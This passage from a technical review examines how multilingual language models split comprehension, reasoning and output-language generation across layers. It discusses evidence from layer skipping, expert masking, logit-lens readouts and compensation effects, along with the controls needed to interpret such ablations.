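They took the highest-scoring weights in each layer and discarded any that also scored highly on a general language test. The remainder were the mathematics weights for that language. They then divided the number of weights that two languages had in common by the number in either set. In Llama 3.2 1B, taking the top 1% of weights, the overlaps were:

| Pair | Overlap |
|---|---|
| German and French | 0.379 |
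| English and French | 0.233 |
| English and German | 0.222 |
| German and Hindi | 0.220 |
| French and Hindi | 0.212 |
| English and Hindi | 0.162 |
| Expected by chance | 0.005 |

Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.22 share about 36% of their weights, which is far more than expected by chance but nowhere near all of them. The overlap was usually highest in the intermediate layers and lower in the early and late layers, as the three-stage account predicts.

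The overlap between English and Hindi is low partly because English always had the most mathematics weights. If English had 100 and Hindi had 40, the overlap would be only 0.4 even if all 40 were also in the English set. Shomali and colleagues mention this explanation and a more speculative one, that non-English languages share weights of their own.

In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the mathematics weights found with the top 0.1% lowered GSM8K scores by 56–66% in all four languages, but lowered reading test scores by only 3–5%. This difference probably overstates how specific these weights are to mathematics, because the models had to write out their solutions on GSM8K but only had to choose an answer on the reading test.

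Removing the English mathematics weights and testing the model in Hindi, then doing the reverse, would show whether the two languages share the weights most important for mathematics. If they do, either removal should lower performance in both languages. Shomali and colleagues report pruning results for each language but no clear test of this kind.

Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, asked whether the weights for mathematics are separate from those for handling a language. They divided four models by layer, assigning the first and last few layers to language and the rest to mathematics. Training only the middle layers on English mathematics raised the average English score on MGSM, the multilingual version of GSM8K, from 78.4% to 79.8%. Training only the outer layers gave 78.2%, and training all layers gave 80.1%.

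These differences favour the middle layers but are very small. They also show where training helps, not which layers the original model needs. *SLAM* (2025) provides similar evidence, with similar limits. Training too few layers on multilingual data left the model weak at understanding other languages, and training too many impaired its reasoning.

Bandarkar and Peng then combined two separately trained copies of each model, taking the outer layers from a copy trained on Bengali, Swahili or Telugu and the middle layers from one trained on English mathematics. The average MGSM score in those languages rose from 19.0% to 21.5%, compared with 20.4% for one model trained on both kinds of text. This suggests that skill in a language and skill in mathematics are partly separable, though a gain of 2.5 points is modest support.

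The two studies are compatible because a model can use many of the same weights for mathematics in different languages, and those weights can be mostly different from the ones it uses to process Bengali input.

### Why a model fails a mathematics problem in Hindi

MGSM would be the natural test for layer skipping, because it has the same problems in English and ten other languages. Few, if any, researchers seem to have published MGSM scores after skipping whole layers.

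Such a score would need careful interpretation, because removing a layer could lower it in several ways. The model might no longer understand Hindi well enough to extract the numbers and the relations between them. It might understand the problem but miscalculate. Or it might solve the problem but answer in English, which would be marked wrong only if the checker requires a Hindi phrase before the final number.

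Even an intact model can fail at mathematics because it handles the language poorly. Bandarkar and Peng's models solved 78.4% of the English problems and 7.9% of the same problems in Telugu. General training in the target language also improved the mathematics scores slightly more than training on English mathematics did. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changes the names and numbers in MGSM problems and adds irrelevant details, found that scores dropped most in languages with little training text.

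A model can also reason correctly but write in the wrong language. In *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025), a fine-tuned Qwen model correctly solved a Russian problem but wrote its reasoning in English. *When Less Language is More* (2025) deliberately caused this by removing the language-specific parts of models' internal vectors. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose in Thai, Bengali and Swahili, but the models answered in those languages much less reliably. A study that scored only the language of the replies would have reported damage even though reasoning had improved.

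Two controls help to separate the explanations. One is the English version of each problem, which keeps the mathematics and removes the need to understand Hindi. The other is bare arithmetic in symbols, which removes nearly all the language. If removing a layer damaged only one ability, the results should look like this:

| Damaged ability | Hindi problem | Same problem in English | Bare arithmetic |
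|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding Hindi | Wrong number | Right | Right |
| Planning the steps | Wrong number | Wrong number | Right |
| Calculating | Wrong number | Wrong number | Wrong |
| Writing Hindi | Right number, explained in English | Right | Right |

Suppose skipping a layer lowers the score by 30 points on the English problems, 45 on the Hindi ones and 28 on bare arithmetic. Most of the Hindi loss then probably comes from calculation, and only the 15 points beyond the English loss need an explanation that involves Hindi. They could come from poorer comprehension, but also from a lower starting score or from solutions that take more tokens.

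The choice of answer checker can affect how much a score appears to change. When Shomali and colleagues removed about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B, its English GSM8K score rose by 19.3% under a strict checker that required a set phrase, but by 4.7% under one that accepted any number in roughly the right place. Most of the apparent gain in mathematics came from a change in answer format. A multilingual test should therefore extract the number in the same lenient way in every language, accept both Hindi and Western digits, and record the language of the explanation separately.

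A model's written steps are also weak evidence of what its layers do. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) trained models to restate a Korean problem, solve it in English and translate the solution back. Adding the translation did not affect performance, and reasoning worked best in English. These steps resemble the three-stage account, but the model uses every layer to write each step, so the method's success does not show that understanding happens in early layers, solving in middle layers and translation in late layers.

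## Telling failed comprehension from wrong-language output

A model can fail a Hindi mathematics problem because it misread the Hindi, or because it solved the problem and then answered in English. The three-stage account assigns these failures to opposite ends of the stack. Three questions about each wrong answer help to tell them apart:

1. Did the model understand the question?
2. Is the content of the answer right in any language?
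3. Is the answer in the requested language?

Suppose a researcher skips some layers and asks in Spanish, "¿Cuántas patas tienen tres arañas?" (How many legs do three spiders have?). The right answer is "veinticuatro", or twenty-four. The table gives an invented output for each kind of failure:

| Output | Understood | Right content | Right language | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tres perros tienen doce patas. (Three dogs have twelve legs.) | No | No | Yes | Comprehension |
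| Tres arañas tienen veintiséis patas. (Three spiders have twenty-six legs.) | Yes | No | Yes | Solving |
| Three spiders have twenty-four legs. | Yes | Yes | No | Output language |

Checking the content first is easiest, because a model that gives the right content in any language has almost certainly understood the question. Wrong answers are harder to diagnose, especially short ones. If the model had written only "doce" (twelve), it might have either mistaken spiders for dogs or multiplied incorrectly.

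Changing the language of the question and the language of the answer separately helps with such cases. If the missing layers damaged only one ability, the results should look like this:

| Question | Requested answer | Reading Spanish damaged | Solving damaged | Writing Spanish damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Spanish | English | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
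| English | Spanish | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| English | English | Right | Wrong | Right |

This design also catches cases where the model solves the problem but states the wrong answer in Spanish. For example, it might work out that the answer is twenty-four but write "cuarenta" (forty). This looks like a failure to solve the problem because the output is in Spanish and its content is wrong. But if the same model answers correctly when allowed to reply in English, the fault is in writing Spanish.

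Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, propose a score for the output language alone. The name stands for "correct concept, correct language". Let A be the set of questions that the model answers correctly in the language of the question, and B the set that it answers correctly in some other language:

CoCo-CoLa ratio = |A − B| / |A Δ B|

The numerator is the number of questions only in A, and the denominator is the number in exactly one of the two sets. Questions whose answers are spelled the same in both languages, such as "Paris", are in both sets, so they don't affect the ratio. If a model answers 30 French questions correctly only in French and 20 correctly only in English, its ratio is 30/50, or 60%.

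The ratio excludes questions the model gets wrong in every language. If removing a layer halved both numbers, to 15 and 10, the ratio would still be 60%. An ablation study therefore needs to report the ratio alongside the share of answers that are right in any language.

### Masking experts at different depths

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, measured content and output language separately after damaging a model at different depths. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers, and proceeded in four steps:

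1. They ran the Belebele reading test through the model in ten languages and recorded which experts the router picked.
2. In each layer, they took the 15 experts that the router picked most often for each language. They called one of these exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of its use across the ten.
3. They masked one language's exclusive experts in five early layers (0–4), five middle layers (22–26) or five late layers (43–47). To do this, they gave each expert a router score of −10⁹, so that the router always picked others.
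4. They tested the model in that language and in the others.

Accuracy on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test, reflects only the content, because the answers are numbers. Chen and colleagues scored the language of the replies separately. They also used XQuAD for reading comprehension and FLORES-200, a translation dataset, to test whether the model could write in a language it was told to use. The table gives averages in percent for the languages whose experts they masked:

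| Masked layers | MGSM accuracy | MGSM replies in the right language | XQuAD | FLORES-200 output in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 90.9 | 61.4 | 97.2 |
| Early | 73.1 | 92.0 | 58.3 | 96.9 |
| Middle | 83.6 | 90.6 | 61.8 | 97.1 |
| Late | 78.4 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 60.9 |

Early masking lowered MGSM accuracy by 11.4 points, nearly twice as much as late masking, but the replies stayed in the right language. Late masking cut the share of replies in the right language by 34 points.

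The contrast is clearest in Bengali, where early masking lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 53.6%, yet 99.2% of replies were still in Bengali. After late masking, accuracy was 72.4%, but only 24.8% of replies were in Bengali. This is a double dissociation, so no single quantity can explain both results. However, the three-stage account predicts a contrast between solving the problem in the middle layers and producing the output language in the late layers, and this result only separates early layers from late ones.

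The effects vary widely around these averages from language to language. Bengali and Swahili account for 87% of the total accuracy loss from early masking, while French accuracy rose slightly. Late masking affected other languages most. Replies in the right language fell from 88.0% to 3.6% in French and from 86.0% to 12.4% in German, though accuracy in both stayed within about two points of the intact model's. Replies to English prompts stayed in English, as expected if English is the model's default.

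(The paper's tables disagree about accuracy after late masking. For Swahili, one gives 20.4% and another 30.4%. The second table's figures would raise the late average to about 80.1%, which makes early masking look even more harmful by comparison.)

### Did early masking damage comprehension?

If accuracy falls while the model still answers in the right language, it may have failed to understand the problem or failed to solve it. Chen and colleagues read sample responses and found that after early masking the model kept misreading or distorting the problem's conditions. Their XQuAD results are weaker evidence of failed comprehension. XQuAD doesn't include Bengali or Swahili, and most of the 3.1-point average drop comes from Greek and English, while Arabic and Russian hardly changed. The paper also labels these scores "language consistency" in the table but treats them in the text as a measure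 of understanding.

The scores in other languages are better evidence. With Bengali's early experts masked, the model solved 94.4% of the English problems, compared with 92.8% when intact. It could still do the mathematics, so the masking damaged its handling of Bengali. The damage may have affected how it read the problem or how it read back its own working, which it also wrote in Bengali.

The model has to read back its own working at each step, which may also explain why late masking lowered accuracy in Bengali and Swahili at all. If the working turns into a mixture of languages, the model may make mistakes in later steps even though the layers that solve the problem are undamaged.

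The experts were not entirely exclusive to one language, either. Masking Bengali's early experts lowered Swahili accuracy by 20.4 points, and masking Swahili's early experts lowered Bengali accuracy by 12.0 points.

On FLORES-200, masking the late experts disrupted the output language even when the source and target languages were the same and the model only had to copy the text. The late experts are therefore needed for writing in a language generally, not just for translating into it. This agrees with Pandhare and Dhoka's finding that late layers change the vector more for Indian languages than for English, even when the model only predicts text in one language.

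Masking experts removes much less than skipping a layer, because attention and the other experts still run. The small effect in the middle layers is therefore not evidence that a model could do without them. Chen and colleagues found few language-exclusive experts there, so they masked few and left the shared experts, which presumably do most of the processing, in place. Masking the same number of randomly chosen experts at each depth would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the language-exclusive ones.

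### Right answers that the last layers lose

In the masking experiment, damaging late layers mostly produced correct content in the wrong language. Even in an undamaged model, late layers can also turn correct content into a wrong answer in the requested language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 2 had to name the capital of Canada in Chinese. The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in English in the middle layers, but the final output was the Chinese word for Toronto.

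Wang and colleagues tested two older models, Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M, on 2,619 facts. Each prompt asked a question and ended with "The answer is:" in the language being tested. When a model answered incorrectly, the right answer typically still rose in the lens's ranking in the middle layers, as it did when the model answered correctly. The wrong answer overtook it only near the final layer, as the model switched to the target language.

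They then replaced the last two of Llama 2's 32 layers, and the last three of BLOOM's 24, with a linear map:

f(h) = Wh + b

They fitted one map per language, using only facts that the model already answered correctly. For each such fact, they calculated how the final vector would respond to small changes in the vector entering the bypassed layers, and W is the average of those responses, multiplied by a scaling factor. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over languages:

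| Model | Intact | Linear map | Fine-tuned on a sample of the facts | Stopped early, output translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71.5 | 76.1 | 72.3 | 13.9 |
| BLOOM-560M | 43.2 | 51.7 | 31.7 | 15.7 |

Consistency, which measures how much the correctly answered facts overlap between two languages, rose from 70.4 to 75.5 in Llama 2 and from 54.2 to 60.3 in BLOOM. The overlap tends to grow whenever accuracy does, so this is not quite a separate result.

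The gain in accuracy shows that the vector entering the last layers often contained enough information for the right answer, which the last layers then lost. A single matrix that treats every fact in a language the same way made fewer mistakes than the layers it replaced, so the late step is prone to errors.

This doesn't show that deleting those layers would help, because the map still converts the vector into the target language. It is an averaged copy of what the layers do when they succeed. The closest test of deletion is in the last column of the table. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's top token before the bypassed layers, then put it through Google Translate. Accuracy fell sharply, partly because single tokens are often fragments of words, which translate poorly. But accuracy in English, which needed no translation, also fell from 81.4% to 43.1% in Llama 2,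 so the last layers do a good deal besides changing the language.

The English results also weaken Wang and colleagues' explanation for the gain. They attribute the errors to the switch from shared concepts to the target language, but a mostly English model such as Llama 2 should need little switching to answer in English. Yet the map raised Llama 2's English accuracy by 3.7 points, against an average of 4.7 in the other languages. In BLOOM, English gained more than any other language. Switching may still explain part of the improvement, since Japanese and Chinese each gained about 7.5 points in Llama 2. The rest looks like a general correction of late errors.

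### How often the answer is right before the end

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* measures how many wrong answers begin as right ones. Its researchers gave Aya-23-8B and Llama 3.1 8B 400 words to translate from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into each of 36 languages, which makes 108 language pairs. They used the logit lens to read out a word at each of the last ten layers, and counted the model as having found the right concept if any layer before the final one produced a correct translation in any language except the source. The share of failures that they blame on the output step is then

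translation failure share = wrong final answers with a right answer at an earlier layer / all wrong final answers

If a model gets 40 of 100 words wrong and the lens finds a correct translation at an earlier layer for 30 of those 40, the share is 75%.

The share exceeded one half in 65% of the language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. Marathi is a typical case of failure at output. When Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi, an earlier layer had given the right answer in another language for 91.1% of the wrong answers. In these cases, the model had stopped producing words in the other languages but did not produce the correct Marathi word.

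Aya fails in the opposite way when Telugu is the source language. On average, the lens showed a right answer in the middle layers for only 25.3% of Telugu words, compared with 84.6% of Spanish ones. The model translated Telugu badly even into French, which it writes well. It apparently failed to comprehend the Telugu words, rather than reaching a right answer and losing it in the late layers.

Increasing model size improved output more than comprehension. In a test on four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama found the right concept about as often as the 8-billion version but produced the right final word more often.

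The method probably overstates how often the model reached the right answer internally, because it counts a match at any of several layers and in any of 35 languages. A word the lens detects at one layer may also have no effect on the model's final answer. Word translation requires little reasoning, so the study cannot separate failed comprehension from failed reasoning.

The middle layers also depended partly on the target language. When Aya translated Spanish words, the share of words with a correct answer at an earlier layer was 32.9 percentage points lower for translations into Amharic than into English. If the model solved every task in a shared form and translated only at the end, the target language should make no difference before the last step.

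### Removing language from the vector

Instead of removing layers or experts, *When Less Language is More* removes information about language from the vector itself. For each layer, the researchers averaged the last-token vectors of prompts in each of 11 languages. They split these averages into a part that all languages share and a set of directions in which the languages differ. If the columns of S are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the edited vector is

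h′ = h − λSSᵀh

where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, the edit removes everything along those directions, and a negative λ amplifies it.

In the main experiment, they removed the language-specific components from the middle layers and restored them in higher layers, which mostly kept the replies in the right language. Average MGSM accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models they tested. The smallest gains mean little on their own, since the same intact Qwen model scored 56.4% in one of the paper's tables and 55.8% in another. But all ten models improved, and amplifying the language-specific components lowered accuracy.

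They then varied the layer at which the removal began. Reasoning improved for most starting layers, and the output language also stayed stable when the removal began in the lower or middle layers. When it began in the upper layers, the shares of reasoning and final answers written in the language of the question fell sharply. The paper calls these shares "reasoning fidelity" and "response fidelity", but they measure only which language the model wrote in, so the drop does not mean that its reasoning got worse.

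This fits the idea that language-specific information matters more near the output than for solving the problem. Part of the pattern could also arise because later layers recover the language after an edit. By default, the researchers edited only the vector of the last prompt token, so later layers could still get the language from the other tokens through attention. Few layers remain to do that after an edit near the top.

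Chen and colleagues made a related change to their mixture-of-experts model, raising the router scores of experts shared between languages and favouring those that English used most. Doing this in the middle layers increased the average score on a mathematics test in six other languages from 80.8% to 82.7%. Doing it in early or late layers lowered the score to just under 80%. They chose the strength of the change that gave the best result, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

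### Training only the outer layers

If early layers process a language and late layers generate it, a model learning a new language should mainly need to change those layers. Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) tested this in *Positional Cognitive Specialization* by teaching Llama 2 7B two Indonesian languages, Javanese and Sundanese, with 52,000 machine-translated instructions and answers. They trained some layers and froze the rest, starting with two trained layers at one end of the stack and adding two more each time. They call the experiment an ablation, although they removed no layers.

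Word translation gave opposite results in the two directions:

- **Into Javanese**, training the last ten layers was enough for high accuracy, while training the first ten gave no improvement.
- **From Javanese**, training the first layers soon came close to training the whole model. Training the last layers hardly helped until the trained block grew large enough to reach the front of the stack.

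Training only the last layers also did poorly on sentiment analysis and school exams, which require the model to understand Javanese but write very little of it. A single quantity such as "amount of Javanese learned" can't explain why training the first layers helps with one direction of translation and training the last layers helps with the other.

Training the first four and last four layers together brought the model within 2–3% of full fine-tuning. Performance fell when Salim and colleagues moved these two blocks towards the middle, so the position of the trained layers mattered as well as their number.

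The design used by Salim and colleagues may overstate the importance of the first and last layers. They always trained the first layers together with the table that turns tokens into vectors, and the last layers together with the unembedding matrix, which scores every possible next token. Some of the skill at writing Javanese could therefore come from new scores for Javanese word pieces rather than from changes in the last layers. Training only the table and the matrix would show how much they contribute.

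Rahmati and colleagues report a similar result for a language that the model already knows. They retrained only the final layers of a model on French after it had learned to answer factual questions in English. It then answered about as accurately, and in French about as often, as a model fully trained on French. As with Tamo and colleagues' repair of Qwen, the layers where training helps may not be the ones causing the failure.

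### Is language present in every layer?

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs? Everywhere*, Martins and Dunn (2026) argue that these features are present throughout the model, including the middle layers, where the findings above could suggest they are absent. They studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors at a given layer.

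They compared Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of 400,000 sentences. In the first, middle and last layers, about 98% or 99% of sentences lay closest to the average vector for their own language. If the middle layer represented only meaning, each version of a sentence should lie equally far from all three averages. They also trained a classifier for each layer to recognise about 200 languages. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and between 0.88 and 0.91 at all the others.

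Such a classifier might only be recognising scripts and familiar words. Thai, the only language in the data written in the Thai script, scored almost 1.00 at every layer, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored about 0.75. Another of their experiments makes it less likely that this fully explains the results. They put an unambiguous sentence in one language before sentences that are identical in Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". The vectors for the ambiguous words moved towards the language of the first sentence, although the words had not changed. When the first sentence was French, the vectors moved less in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

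These findings are compatible with the high similarity between languages that Tamo and colleagues measured in middle layers, because two vectors can be almost the same and still differ in a small, reliable way. For example, if the English version of a sentence has the vector (10, 1) and the Hindi version has (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the sign of the second number always identifies the language.

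Information about language can also be present throughout the stack even if it is causally important mainly at the ends. A classifier can show that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. In *When Less Language is More*, removing language-specific components from the middle layers improved accuracy on mathematics. Classifier scores also rise very little, if at all, towards the end of the stack, even though masking experts there had by far the largest effect on the output language. These scores are therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing a layer.

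The three-stage account even requires the middle layers to carry some information about language. Each layer's attention can use only the vectors that reach that layer, so if a late layer produces Spanish because the prompt asked for it, information about that request must have passed through all the layers before it.

The objection does hold against a stricter version of the account, in which early layers convert a question into a language-free or English form and discard the original language. Martins and Dunn tested one small model and do not rule out that its middle layers also hold concepts shared across languages. But they give good reason to define "language-agnostic" when applying it to those layers, since a layer could encode which language a question is in and still do the same arithmetic for every language.

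If a model answers a Spanish question in English after a middle layer is skipped, that layer may have helped set the output language, or skipping it may have disrupted a language signal that earlier layers produced and later layers needed. Counting the English replies cannot distinguish between these explanations. Restoring only the language signal after the skipped layer could help, because a return to Spanish would show that the later layers can still produce it.

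## Ruling out other explanations for a collapse

Suppose that skipping layer 20 makes a model answer Spanish questions in English, while the content of its answers stays right. Layer 20 may control the output language, or the skip may have given layer 21 a vector unlike anything it processed in training, or caused general damage that appears first in Spanish. Conversely, a layer that does control the output language can look unimportant if other layers compensate when it is skipped.

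### Unfamiliar input to the next layer

Training adjusts each layer to the vectors that earlier layers produce. When layer 20 is skipped, layer 21 receives the output of layer 19 instead. If that output lies far outside the range of layer 21's usual inputs, layer 21 may turn it into something useless. Performance in Spanish could then collapse even if layer 20 had no special role in Spanish.

Middle layers still work fairly well on unfamiliar input. Sun, Pickett and colleagues rearranged the middle layers of Llama 2 7B without retraining it in *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024). Running a block of these layers in reverse or random order did less damage than skipping the block, so the layers still contributed something useful when their input came from a different layer than usual. Lad and colleagues found that swapping two adjacent middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

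Another experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how harmful unfamiliar input can be. They replaced every layer in the block with a copy of the centre layer, and the model's score soon fell to chance, far below its score when they skipped the block. Both versions lacked the block's other layers, so the repeated centre layer caused the extra harm. It kept adding similar contributions, which moved the vectors away from anything the later layers normally receive.

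Tasks also differ in how well they tolerate such changes. When Sun and colleagues reversed the order of the middle layers without removing any, scores on school mathematics and science exams fell faster than scores on commonsense tests. When they instead ran the middle layers in parallel and averaged their outputs, the model set up the right calculations for one problem but wrote that 16.50 × 3 is 50.50. Nepal and colleagues saw the same kind of error after removing layers critical for mathematics. Performance can therefore collapse on one task alone even when every layer is still present.

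A researcher can check how unusual the new input is by comparing the change with natural variation between inputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for interventions on a Gemma 3 model. The altered vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Vectors from different trials without an intervention mostly had similarities of 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11, so the changes were about as small as ordinary differences between trials.

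The same study has a more convincing control. Replacing the vector at one token restored 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence, while replacing it at the next token restored none. Before the replacement, the vectors at both tokens had a similarity of 0.999 to the originals. General disruption should have had similar effects at both tokens.

Skipping a layer usually disturbs the vector much more than that. For each token, the cosine similarity between the next layer's new input and its usual input is one minus the skipped layer's Block Influence. Skipping the layers that turn the vector most therefore gives the next layer the least familiar input direction. A useful control is to skip another layer that disturbs the vector about as much. If Spanish performance doesn't collapse then, unfamiliar input alone is a less likely explanation.

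### When zero is not neutral

Setting a component to zero can also insert a false signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a is a component's value on one prompt, m the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and v the value that the researcher inserts, the dose is

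λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 inserts the value from the opposite prompt.

Suppose that a neuron has the value 6 on a request for Spanish and 2 on a request for English. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero on the Spanish prompt gives a dose of (0 − 4) / (6 − 4) = −2. This puts the neuron twice as far below the midpoint as a request for English would. Replacing its value with an average of 5 gives a dose of 0.5, which keeps half of the Spanish signal.

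A researcher can address this by lowering the neuron's activation gradually. If English replies become more common as the activation falls from 6 to 2, the neuron probably helps to set the language. If they appear only below 2, the researcher may have created a state that no prompt produces.

Even careful methods can easily push a model's vectors outside their natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common editing methods, and all three produced vectors that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other. The model's behaviour can still look right after such an edit, so good behaviour does not show that the vectors stayed in range.

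### When later layers compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) found that a language model can partly make up for a missing layer while it runs, without retraining. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Other researchers call it self-repair.

They gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways:

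- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's chosen token. The researchers found it by applying the unembedding matrix to that output.
- The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. If later layers merely lost information, it should have been at least as large. After attention in layer 18 was removed, for example, attention in layer 20 raised the correct token's score more than before. Late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that contributed 10 points would appear to contribute only about 3.

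Compensation can create a false dissociation. Suppose that a layer adds 10 points to the correct token in both English and Hindi. If later layers restore 7 of those points in English but only 2 in Hindi when the layer is ablated, the net loss is 3 points in English and 8 in Hindi, and the layer looks specialised for Hindi. Comparing the layer's direct effects would reveal the mistake, because they are 10 points in both languages. McGrath and colleagues tested only English facts, so whether compensation differs between languages remains open.

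This test works only for layers that affect the final scores directly. In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, because they act through the layers that follow. The test is therefore better suited to claims about writing a language than understanding it.

"Self-repair" suggests that spare parts switch on after damage, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts already work the same way in the intact model. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the dose to these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the verdict:

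E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the support that does not depend on the main neurons, and γ is how strongly the component responds to them. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, where λ = 1, the component opposes the verdict by 2. When the researcher removes the signal, λ is 0 and the component supports the verdict by 1. It has made up for 3 points of the loss without changing how it works.

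Of the 81 components, 68 fitted this pattern reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. The researchers chose components associated with words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, a small performance loss after ablation does not show that the model contains a duplicate of the ablated part, because the ablation may have stopped something from suppressing the answer.

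Whole layers interact in a similar way. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, a layer's contribution partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers subtracted a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, as skipping does, the similarity became positive, most strongly in early layers, meaning that the next layer now added some of what was missing. They caution that this input is unusual, so the response may not come from the same mechanism as the ordinary corrections.

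### When layers back each other up

Suppose removing layer A lowers a translation score by 2 points, removing layer B lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 40. The separate losses add up to 5 points, so a sweep that removes one layer at a time would miss the other 35. Both layers would look dispensable, although the model needs at least one of them to translate well.

Removing A and B could produce the 35 points even if the two layers do different jobs. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) attributes such effects to the changed input that later layers receive, and two moderate changes might together push that input out of range. A threshold could also be responsible. Suppose the right word scores 4 units above the next-best word, and removing either layer cuts that lead by 3. The model would still choose the right word after either removal but not after both, even if the layers do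 unrelated work. Measuring the lead itself would reveal this, because removing both layers would cut it by exactly 6 units, the sum of the separate cuts.

Joint effects account for a substantial part of the damage in real models. Su and colleagues compared the actual rise in Qwen3-1.7B's prediction loss with the sum of the rises from removing each pair of layers alone. The average gap was 21% of the loss with two pairs missing and 50% with six. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap grew from 7% to 25%.

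Removing two layers together can also harm performance less than the sum of their separate effects. If removing either layer alone ruins the model, removing both cannot make it much worse. Su and colleagues found this for the few pairs of layers whose removal more than doubled perplexity, most of them near the start of the stack. For such pairs, the smaller combined drop is a floor effect and isn't evidence of whether the layers share a function.

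Layers with similar vectors may be the wrong place to look for backups. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) measured the joint effects of pairs of layers, meaning what two layers compute only together. In all seven models it studied, pairs with more similar vectors tended to have weaker joint effects. Some joint effects also appeared only in groups of three or more layers. If any one of layers A, B and C is enough to translate, removing one or two of them does no harm, so their role becomes visible only when all three are removed.

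Testing every pair of layers in a 32-layer model takes 496 runs, and testing every group of three takes 4,960. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search that needs fewer runs. The researcher removes the component of interest, then also removes each of the others in turn, and looks for components whose importance has grown. In a 32-layer model, this takes 31 further runs for each layer under study.

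The method recovered known backup attention heads in GPT-2 on the task of completing sentences about two named people. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to test the damaged model. Measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

Supporting a claim about language requires running this search on both the monolingual and the cross-lingual task. If removing A and B together lowers the score by 40 points in translation and 38 in English paraphrase, each can compensate for the loss of the other in something that both tasks require.

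### Layers that every task needs

Removing a model's first layer ruins its performance on almost every task. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, called layers with this effect "cornerstone layers". They tested two Llama 3 models and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, on six English multiple-choice tests, and counted each layer's attention and feed-forward parts as separate layers. In Llama 3 8B, the cornerstones were both parts of the first layer and the feed-forward part of the second.

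Removing one cornerstone from that model lowered performance by 29.3% on average, often to the level of guessing, while removing any other part lowered it by 1.6%. The researchers suggest that the other parts have overlapping functions, which would explain why removing any one of them has little effect.

Lad and colleagues argue that the first layer is important because it acts as an extension of the table that turns tokens into vectors. Without this layer, later layers lack basic information about the immediate context and receive input unlike any they received in training. Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen models missing layer 1, and Llama models missing either of their first two layers, could not write coherent text.

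*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out that earlier researchers had found the first layer exceptionally important in image-recognition networks with residual connections, so the pattern is not specific to language models. A Hindi score that collapses without the first layer is therefore no evidence that the layer has a role in understanding Hindi.

Damage to the last layers can cause the same problem for claims about how a model writes in a particular language. In Pythia models, swapping the last two layers was about as catastrophic as removing the first layer. A model that can no longer produce sensible tokens will stop replying in Hindi, even if the removed layer had nothing to do with choosing the language.

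Researchers can check whether a collapse reflects the loss of a particular function by adding tasks that don't need that function. For a claim about understanding Hindi, these could be English questions, copying English text and symbolic arithmetic. If all of them fall to chance along with the Hindi score, the experiment provides no information about language. The first layers may still have a language function as well as a general one. Chen and colleagues found evidence of such a function by masking only the experts that served a particular language, which left English mathematics intact.

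### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another. Dumas and colleagues used it to change the language of a translated word without changing its meaning. Patching can support an ablation result because it tests whether a particular vector is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model needs a layer.

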